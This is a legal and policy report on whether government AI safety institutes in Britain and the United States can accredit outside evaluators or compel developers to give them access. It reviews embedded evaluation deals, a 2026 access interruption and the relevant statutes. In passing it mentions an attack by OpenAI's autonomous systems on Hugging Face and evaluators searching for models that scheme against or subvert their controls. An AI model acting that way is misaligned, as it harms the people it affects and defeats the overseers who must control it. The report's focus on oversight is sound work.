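# Legal authority of government AI safety institutes to accredit outside evaluators

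## What accreditation and compelled access require in law

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models and advise their governments on the risks. Britain set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards and does not regulate. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and became CAISSI after an executive order of September 29, 2026. The nearest equivalent in the European Union is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada also have institutes. AISI and CAISSI do most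 of their model testing under voluntary access agreements with developers.

Private organizations increasingly do similar work. An outside evaluator is an organization independent of the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety practices. One reason for outside evaluation is that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have a commercial interest in favorable findings about their own products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish all the evidence behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to an evaluator who can report on it.

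Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late. A model can do damage while its developer uses it internally, long before release, and much of the risk depends on the monitors and procedures around the model. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, points to the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. That behavior arose much earlier in development than any final test would have covered. If Apollo is right, the evidence worth having is inside the company, and an outsider needs either permission or a legal power to get it.

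### How evaluators get in today

Outside evaluators get access with the developer's permission. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic chose METR, and it also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic set the criteria itself, requiring expertise in assessing frontier models and independence, which excludes evaluators that hold equity in the company.

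METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within one. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

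METR had no legal power to insist on disclosure in either of two assessments of AI developers, and readers learned more from one than the other because of what the developers agreed to release. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. For that assessment Anthropic had a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow categories it had described in October. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the earlier pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In that report METR stated that, apart from exceptions it flagged, no further redacted information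 was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on every request for further access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

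The other three have different jobs. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

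Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, so it wrote its own. In September, Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants assessors to follow. One principle is to allow time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's ordinary testing contracts had already restricted publication further. The excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before publishing anything.

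No public body approves the evaluator in any of these arrangements, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, does not change that. Its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules. Still, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and OpenAI's remark about missing standards supports the objection.

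Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but the two differ in legal authority. An act of Congress gives US bank examiners their access, and the bank cannot revoke it. Gyges (2026) writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. That may be slightly too strong, since a signed agreement can bind Anthropic while it runs. But Anthropic chose to sign and can decline to renew.

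### Five acts and the authority each needs

Calls for governments to "approve" evaluators tend to conflate five acts: hiring an evaluator, listing it, accrediting it, licensing it, and forcing a developer to give it access. Under an old rule, a government can buy services, publish its opinions and sign agreements without legislation, much as a company can. It needs legislation to put duties on people who have not agreed to them, punish them for refusing, or reserve a line of work for firms it prefers. English judges held in the Case of Proclamations (1610) that the king could not create new offenses by proclamation, and in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) that the king's messengers could not search a man's house and papers without legal authority. US agencies are more constrained because they have only the powers Congress gives them, so even a modest program needs some statutory basis, though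 a broadly worded one often suffices.

To hire an evaluator as a contractor, an institute needs a budget and must follow the ordinary purchasing rules. The institute pays a firm to write tests, run them or check somebody else's results, and the firm owes its duties to the institute. The developer is not a party to the contract, so the contractor can work on an unreleased model only if the developer has already given the institute access on terms that allow it to bring in contractors.

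An institute can also, as a matter of policy, publish its criteria, assess applicants and list the evaluators it approves. Nobody has to consult the list, and a firm left off it can keep testing. A court might ask whether the institute stayed within its remit and treated applicants fairly, and would probably examine the decision more closely if a firm lost its business by being left off. The list gains force when a contract refers to it. A government department could refuse to buy any model that a listed evaluator had not tested, but that would bind only companies that want to sell to the department.

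Accreditation is a formal finding by a recognized body that an organization is competent to do a defined kind of testing. It usually involves a written standard, repeat inspections and the possibility of withdrawal. Private accreditors already do this for testing laboratories under contract, so accreditation does not in itself require a statute. A government institute would need authority to run the scheme and probably to charge for it, and it is unclear whether a general mandate to develop tests and standards covers this. An institute could also call itself an accreditor without anyone else accepting its certificates. Legislation becomes necessary once accreditation has consequences for people who never applied for it, most clearly when a rule requires developers to use an accredited firm.

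Licensing always needs a statute, because a license is permission to do a job that the law otherwise forbids. Only a legislature, or a regulator using powers that a legislature gave it, can impose that prohibition. Where anyone may test a model with the developer's consent, any "licenses" an institute issued would in effect be certificates. One US bill would have the government license private assessors called independent verification organizations.

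Compelled access is access that the law requires a developer to give, with a penalty for refusal. Because it overrides the developer's control of its premises, computers and trade secrets, it needs a statute more clearly than any of the other acts do. A US statute would also face constitutional limits. American courts can treat trade secrets as property, for which the government may owe compensation, and they generally expect a business to have a chance to contest an inspection demand before a neutral decision-maker. A statute that lets an institute inspect a model does not automatically let it send a private firm in its place. A legislature that wants outside evaluators inside the company must provide for them or let the institute appoint them to act on its behalf.

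Governments have softer ways to get access to a model. They can make access a condition of buying it, as with the list. They can also hint at legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the September accord legal force, and companies may well keep a promise they made knowing it could become law. A public pledge can also carry some legal weight, because US consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. But that law only punishes the deception and does not entitle evaluators to access.

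### One small firm and an unreleased model

Suppose Larkmoor, a firm of nine people, tests whether AI models give real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. It wants to examine a model that a developer plans to release in three months, in a version without the usual refusals, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. Developers sometimes share such versions, as OpenAI did when it gave biosafety testers models with and without safety measures, but this developer has not answered Larkmoor's emails.

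A contract with the national institute would bring Larkmoor some income. It might also give Larkmoor access to the model, if the developer has an agreement with the institute that covers contractors. If the agreement does not cover contractors, Larkmoor writes test questions, the institute's staff run them, and Larkmoor sees whatever results the agreement lets the staff share.

A place on an official list gives Larkmoor a credential it can cite when it next emails a developer. That could be valuable while six companies are looking for an auditor before the end of December, but the developer can still hire another auditor or none.

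Accreditation would give the developer better information about Larkmoor, because an assessor would have checked its methods, staff, conflicts of interest and handling of hazardous material, though only for biological testing. Much of Desai's objection would then no longer apply to Larkmoor. The developer could still refuse, and if it agreed, it would impose its usual confidentiality terms. Larkmoor's report might then lose most of its evidence, as METR's did.

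Licensing would force unlicensed firms to stop doing evaluations, including Larkmoor if it could not afford to qualify, which is a real worry for a firm of nine. A license would not give Larkmoor access to a developer's model. Even if the same statute required every developer to hire a licensed evaluator, a developer could choose one it expected to be easier to deal with.

Whether a power to compel access would help Larkmoor would depend on who held it. If the institute could appoint an evaluator and appointed Larkmoor, the developer would have to admit the firm or pay a penalty. If only the institute's own staff could enter, Larkmoor would still have to ask the developer for access. A right of entry for any firm that asked would be dangerous, because the developer would have to give a model without safeguards to people nobody had vetted.

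### The four questions

The position of any institute depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What created the body? Some institutes have a statutory footing, which means that an act of the legislature sets out their existence, duties or powers. Others exist because a minister or an agency head decided to set them up. Those can still hire, publish and sign agreements, but a successor can rename or close them without a vote.
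2. May it vet evaluators? A power to publish guidance on good testing is weaker than a power to accredit, and neither amounts to a power to license. It also matters whether anyone has to act on the result.
3. May it compel access? If it may, the details to look for are the penalty, the models that the duty covers, and whether the institute can send in an outside firm or only its own staff.
4. Can it carry out the work? Vetting takes people who understand frontier models well enough to judge other testers, money that does not come from the firms under review on terms they control, and enough distance from developers to turn down an evaluator that a developer likes.

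## The UK AI Security Institute

No act of Parliament created AISI. The Conservative government set up a taskforce in 2023 to study the newest AI models, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made it a permanent institute that November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government's founding paper described AISI as a research body and ruled out a regulatory role. Legally, AISI is a group of civil servants in a government department, not a company or public corporation. It therefore cannot own anything or sign contracts in its own name, and the department signs for it.

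It is now hard to establish which department that is. For most of its life AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its website still listed it there on November 30, 2026, on the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But a 2026 government reorganization appears to have divided DSIT's work. The AI minister's speech of October 12, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), was published under the names of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On the same day AISI issued a joint press release with the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the culture and digital department. DSIT's name is on neither document. The Cabinet Office had also answered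 press questions about AISI in early September, although Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, still called it a DSIT directorate. The Cabinet Office therefore seems the most likely home, but a shared press release is weak evidence of who employs the staff.

No act of Parliament established AISI, so a prime minister can move it between departments without asking Parliament. A move would not change its powers, which are the ordinary powers of ministers.

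### What ministers can do without a statute

Under the Ram doctrine, a broad British view of the government's power to act without legislation, ministers may do whatever a private person may do unless a law forbids it. The doctrine is named after a 1945 memorandum by Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter, and lawyers dispute how far it goes. In 2013 a House of Lords committee objected that the comparison with a private person is misleading, because ministers must also act fairly, rationally and for public purposes. The same year, in a case brought by New College London, the Supreme Court accepted that the government has some general administrative powers to carry on its ordinary business, but left their limits open. AISI's work probably fits even the narrower readings of these powers, because testing a model with its owner's permission overrides nobody's rights. For research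 grants, ministers can also rely on section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets them spend money on scientific research and on spreading its results.

These powers cover most of what AISI does. It can test any model that a developer hands over, pay outside firms to build tests, fund academics, and publish its findings within any confidentiality terms it has accepted.

AISI could probably grade outside evaluators as well. The nearest precedent is a child-protection case, *R v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte C*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2000. The health department kept an index of people whose suitability to work with children it doubted, and employers could check a name before hiring. A person on the index argued that the department had no right to keep it because no statute authorized it, but the court disagreed. By then Parliament had passed the Protection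 of Children Act 1999, which replaced the index with a statutory list, required childcare organizations to check it, and let people on it appeal to a tribunal. By the court's reasoning, AISI could publish a list of evaluators it trusts, or even of those it does not, as long as it treated them fairly. Parliament would have to pass an act before anyone was required to consult the list.

AISI cannot demand a model, enter a developer's offices, fine a company that refuses to cooperate, or bar an evaluator. If a firm that AISI thought incompetent tested a model with the developer's consent, AISI could do little more than criticize the work and decline to hire the firm. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as relying on the labs' goodwill and adds that only legislation could change this. The memoranda of understanding that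 the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 do not help much, because they record intentions and do not bind either side. A binding contract would be stronger, but a developer would have to agree to it.

Other British regulators have the powers that AISI lacks, and they can use them through outsiders. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, order a firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person." The authority can appoint that person itself or approve the firm's choice, and it keeps a panel of vetted reviewers. People who have provided services to the firm must give the reviewer reasonable help. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, a similar power over online platforms. These laws are precedents for letting a public body vet outside experts and send them into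 a company without its consent, but Parliament has not passed one for frontier AI.

### The interruption of September 2026

In September 2026 a foreign government briefly interfered with AISI's access to the companies it depends on. The trouble began on September 1, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model for cybersecurity and life sciences, and made it available only to approved organizations in the United States. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that AISI was not among the testers, the first time Anthropic had left it out before a release. According to Jones, OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI tested its Astra model the same week. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

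On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on September 25 (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The administration official also told Politico that the companies were American and that this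 had been the policy for every new frontier model.

On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the US administration had reversed itself. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, after what it called work with the developers and the US government. These models include Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

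Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. Nobody has published the dates when the White House made and withdrew its request, so the actual interruption may have been longer. The figure also leaves out Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had kept from AISI for more than three weeks before Politico's story. It is unclear whether Anthropic made that choice itself or was already following the US government's wishes. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners abroad, which fits either explanation.

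AISI's access depends on the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw and, as this episode showed, its own government can influence. A request was apparently enough, and press reports mention no order or statute behind it. Muncaster writes that the administration had "blocked" access for testers outside the United States, which is a stronger claim than the other accounts support. AISI had no legal remedy against either company, because neither had any obligation to it. Access resumed after a decision in Washington, although the British government had evidently argued for restoring it.

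The interruption would also have stopped any outside evaluator that had access to models through AISI. If the imaginary firm Larkmoor had been testing an unreleased American model for dangerous biological knowledge as AISI's contractor, its work would have stopped during those weeks, even if AISI had accredited it.

A British statute would not necessarily have secured continued access to the models. The United States can do more than make requests. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect cut off foreign users. Had Britain been able to compel access in September, Washington could have responded with a similar restriction, leaving Anthropic with contradictory orders from two governments. A company in that position usually obeys the government that can do it more harm. Anthropic might also have kept the model out of Britain, in which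 case a British duty attached to models on sale there would not have applied.

AISI could presumably still study Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models as any customer could after their launch on September 22. That is much weaker than early access, because the public versions have their safeguards switched on and the developers have already decided to release them. Still, AISI lost only a particular kind of testing for a few weeks, and the companies did not repudiate the arrangement. Voluntary access probably survives disagreements about as well as the US–UK relationship does, and in this case it recovered quickly.

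### Promises of legislation

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This promise gave AISI no power. After Labour won the election, the government used more cautious wording in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out its program for the parliamentary session. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The list of bills published with the speech contained no AI bill.

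In autumn 2024, ministers said that legislation would put the institute on a statutory footing. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said in November that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body with its own leadership outside a minister's daily control. This was the most specific promise any government had made about AISI's powers. It would have changed the answers to two of the four questions in the previous section, on what created the body and whether it may compel access. Kyle did not propose that the institute vet private evaluators.

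The government delayed its planned AI bill in early 2025, reportedly because ministers wanted to stay aligned with the new Trump administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. By June 2025 ministers were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and the expected date had slipped by at least another year. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also shifted the institute's emphasis toward crime and national security, without needing legislation.

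The cabinet minister now responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan, returned to the subject in a speech on October 12, 2026, the day after the *Telegraph* story. Narayan promised to use every power available and to "legislate wherever necessary," but the measures were narrower. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the government "will explore strengthening parts of" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal better with AI. Muncaster reports this as a plan to amend the bill, but "explore" does not commit ministers to amending it. The ideas under consideration include identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and ensuring that serious incidents can be properly reviewed.

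Even if Parliament adopted all of that, AISI would not gain the power that Kyle had described. A duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong, while AISI is mainly interested in models that nobody outside the company has used yet. The cyber bill also works through existing regulators, each supervising the essential services in its own sector. A power to review serious incidents could come closer to what Kyle described, because a reviewer would need to see the model that caused the harm, but the government has not said who would hold that power. On evaluators, the Cabinet Office promised to support AI verification, which means checking claims about how a system was developed and tested, and said details would follow in the coming months. AISI can already publish standards, and Narayan said it would help shape technical standards and publish an initial view of where it wanted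 progress.

AISI directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 29, and the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) became public the next day. Burnham read two passages to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, and Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the transcript. One passage is about companies using AI to build their next models. In the other, the directors write that AI capabilities could, on the current course, outrun "the ability to oversee and control them," while stressing that they remain highly uncertain. AISI also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These findings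 strengthen the argument for oversight, but they do not address who should be able to compel a developer or approve an evaluator.

Burnham set out four principles for the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The third is independent verification, under which independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs," could check whether developers are managing risks effectively. He did not say who would choose the experts or what would happen if a lab refused them. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, pressed him on the point by citing Anthropic's recent redaction of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had been talking directly to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the initiative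 as a call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Such an agreement would still need domestic law before a British official could use it against a company.

In September the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel put forward the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. According to Jones, the bill would ban anyone in Britain from developing superintelligent AI and require ministers to monitor and restrict systems that might lead to it. Monitoring would presumably require some power to inspect companies. Bills from individual members rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

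### Lord Holmes's bill

The British bill that has come closest to creating a licensing or accreditation regime for AI evaluators was also a private member's bill. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in November 2023, the same month Sunak launched the institute.

The bill would have required the government to create a body called the AI Authority. Most of its functions under Clause 1 concerned coordination, such as looking for gaps between existing regulators, monitoring risks across the economy and supporting trial schemes for new products. Another was to "accredit independent AI auditors." Clause 5 would have required the government to make regulations obliging any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to let third parties accredited by the Authority audit its processes and systems.

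This combined two of the five acts in the previous section, accreditation and compelled access. An auditor approved by the Authority would have had a legal means of gaining access to a developer, while other auditors would still have needed the developer's permission. That is close to what people mean when they call for government-approved evaluators, and a firm like Larkmoor would have benefited considerably.

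But the clauses were only an outline. They did not specify what an auditor had to know, how independent it had to be, who would pay, how often audits would take place or whether an auditor could see an unreleased model. Regulations would have had to settle these questions and set the penalties. The duty was also very broad, since a dental practice with an AI booking assistant "uses" AI just as a frontier developer does. A government could have narrowed the duty in the regulations, but the bill itself did not distinguish between the two.

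The bill also did not mention AISI. The Authority was to be a separate body, and ministers would have had to decide whether AISI would advise it, merge with it or continue alongside it. AISI's testers knew more about frontier models than anyone else in government, so without them the Authority would have struggled to assess auditors of those models.

The Conservative government opposed the bill as premature, preferring to let existing regulators apply general principles. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election later that month, before the Commons had debated it. Holmes reintroduced it largely unchanged in March 2025. The Labour government did not adopt it, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. No government bill has since proposed accrediting AI auditors.

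### The argument over a statute

A statute could make AISI a separate body, with a remit that ministers could not change on their own. It could also require developers to give the institute access. Parliament can do either without the other. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, has its own act, passed in 2022, but no power over anybody. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, much as AISI is part of its own department, but legislation allows its inspectors to enter premises, take evidence and question witnesses.

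The main argument for a statute is that it would secure the institute's access. Kyle's 2024 proposal rested on this argument, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued that year that the institute needed statutory powers. The events of September 2026 made the argument more vivid. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from them that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, although they recommend that it depend less on early testing. A second argument is that a statute would make the institute more independent. An institute that answers daily to ministers may find it awkward to criticize a company whose investment those ministers are courting, and it has no protection if they lose interest in the subject.

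A historical argument in Narayan's speech supports the case, perhaps more than he intended. He said that early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate of four. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the act that created the inspectors also gave them the right to enter a mill while it was running, whereas AISI, which has expertise the first inspectors could not have matched, still has to ask for access.

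The most serious objection is that compulsion would damage cooperation. Developers give AISI access to unreleased models and sometimes to versions without the usual safeguards, and their engineers explain things that no statute would list. If refusing could lead to a fine, company lawyers would manage the relationship, and the institute might get only what the act required. The founding decision to keep AISI out of regulation reflected a similar concern. The NCSC works on the same principle. It does not regulate, and it has told organizations that it will not pass details of their cyber incidents to the data protection regulator without their consent, so that victims feel safe calling for help.

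This objection is right about candor but weaker about access. The air accident investigators are a technical body with a right to evidence, but they are not a regulator. They look for causes without assigning blame, and a separate authority licenses the airlines. An AI statute could follow that pattern by giving AISI a right to test and leaving any punishment to another body. Developers could still offer more than the minimum, and would have some reason to, because an evaluator who understands a model is less likely to misjudge it. If Burnham's account of his conversations is accurate, some people in the labs would also accept more intervention than they did in 2024.

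Others worry about the burden on companies. Muncaster reports that Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks responded to the October measures by warning against heavy-handed regulation that stifles British competitiveness. Baker also said that the success of mandatory incident reporting would depend on which organizations it covers and what counts as "frontier." Any access statute would face the same difficulty in defining its scope. A threshold based on training compute can go out of date within a couple of years, and a looser test makes litigation more likely.

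The remaining difficulty, jurisdiction, seems the hardest for supporters of a statute to answer. A British law could reach the British business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American companies, and it would have more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But it could not stop the US government from forbidding the export of a model. In 2025, ministers justified delay by saying that Britain should not get ahead of the United States. That reason has weakened a little, since Trump's resistance to binding safety rules appears to be shifting. A British statute and an agreement with the US government would work much better together than either would alone.

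AISI could help vet evaluators before any of this is settled. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, certify the firms that meet them. Government buyers would have a list of certified suppliers, and a certificate might help a firm win private work too. The proposal would take AISI beyond its present remit as a security research body, which they say would need a deliberate political decision. It would probably not need an act of Parliament, because firms would apply voluntarily and the government would use the certificates mainly in its own purchasing, but frontier developers could ignore the scheme.

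## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now CAISSI

British ministers may do most of what a private person may do, which is why AISI could start work without an act of Parliament. A US federal agency, by contrast, has no power to act until Congress confers it, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). A presidential order does not by itself supply that power. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Court struck down the order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

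CAISSI therefore needs statutory authority for everything it does, but no statute establishes the center. Congress has given it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but an appropriation normally pays for work that an agency already has the authority to do. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* cites no statute. In practice, the center uses the powers of NIST, its parent agency.

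### Laws that support testing by consent

The NIST Act authorizes the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to develop measurements and test methods, help industry with voluntary standards, and sign contracts and research agreements for those purposes. Assessing what an AI model can do is a kind of measurement, so the act fairly clearly covers the center's testing.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defense bill, gave NIST more specific authority to work on AI. It added a section to the NIST Act that directs the agency to support research on measuring AI systems, help develop technical standards for trustworthy ones, and write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in 2023. In 2022 Congress also allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or succumb to attack.

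A 1986 law on cooperative research and development agreements gives developers a reason to cooperate. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory works on a project with a company and contributes staff, equipment and know-how, but not money. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets it receives from the company, and it can keep some of the joint results confidential for up to five years. A developer can therefore lend NIST an unreleased model without much risk that a competitor will learn the details through a freedom-of-information request.

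Each of these laws supports testing only when the developer agrees to it. None requires a company to hand over a model, answer questions or admit inspectors, and none sets a penalty for refusing. A court would probably not read them more broadly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance. An agency that tried to order Google to surrender a model, based on a mandate to help industry with standards, would very likely lose.

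After the World Trade Center fell, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send a team to investigate a serious building failure. The team may enter the site and inspect records, and NIST can subpoena witnesses and documents. Every team must include experts from outside the agency, whom NIST's director chooses. The Act therefore lets NIST send outside specialists onto private property without the owner's consent, but only to investigate building failures.

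### The orders, the names and the developer agreements

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, which required NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI models and for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within days. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but the institute continued because the department had set it up by its own decision and NIST's statutory powers had not changed.

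For the same reason, officials could rename the institute at will. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission centered on national security and American competitiveness. The present name followed Trump's order of September 29, 2026, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Establishing the institute by statute would have given its name some protection. Trump could make "Department of War" only a secondary designation for the Defense Department, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, because Congress had fixed the department's legal name.

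The institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements would give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. Three of those developers, Google, Microsoft and xAI, signed agreements in 2026.

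The center doesn't need the developer's agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model openly in June 2026. The center's legal weakness therefore mainly affects closed and unreleased models, which include the most capable American systems.

### What an agreement with an evaluator could confer

CAISSI's mission statement commits it to voluntary agreements with "private sector SI developers and evaluators." Including evaluators could look like a first step toward approving them. NIST has the authority to sign such agreements. In 2024 it used cooperative research agreements to bring more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits into an AI safety consortium, many of which did not develop frontier models.

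Under such an agreement, an evaluator could work with the center's staff, compare methods, use government equipment and receive information that the center does not publish. The evaluator could not receive federal money under a cooperative research agreement, so the center would need an ordinary contract or a grant to pay it. The evaluator also could not receive a developer's unreleased model without the developer's consent, because the confidentiality rules that reassure developers prevent NIST from passing their secrets to a third party.

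Scale AI, which sells training data and model testing, provides a precedent. In February 2025 the company announced that the institute had selected it as the first approved third-party evaluator. Any firm could already test a model with the developer's permission, and the approval did not require developers to use Scale or accept its results. Scale gained a credential and a working relationship with the institute's staff, which led to a public benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

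The choice of Scale also shows why approval needs published criteria. Four months after the announcement, Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of the company. An approved evaluator now had a large shareholder whose products it might have to judge. An accreditor would normally have a rule for this and would review the certificate. An institute that has only signed an agreement can end it or let it expire, but outsiders cannot tell what standard it is applying.

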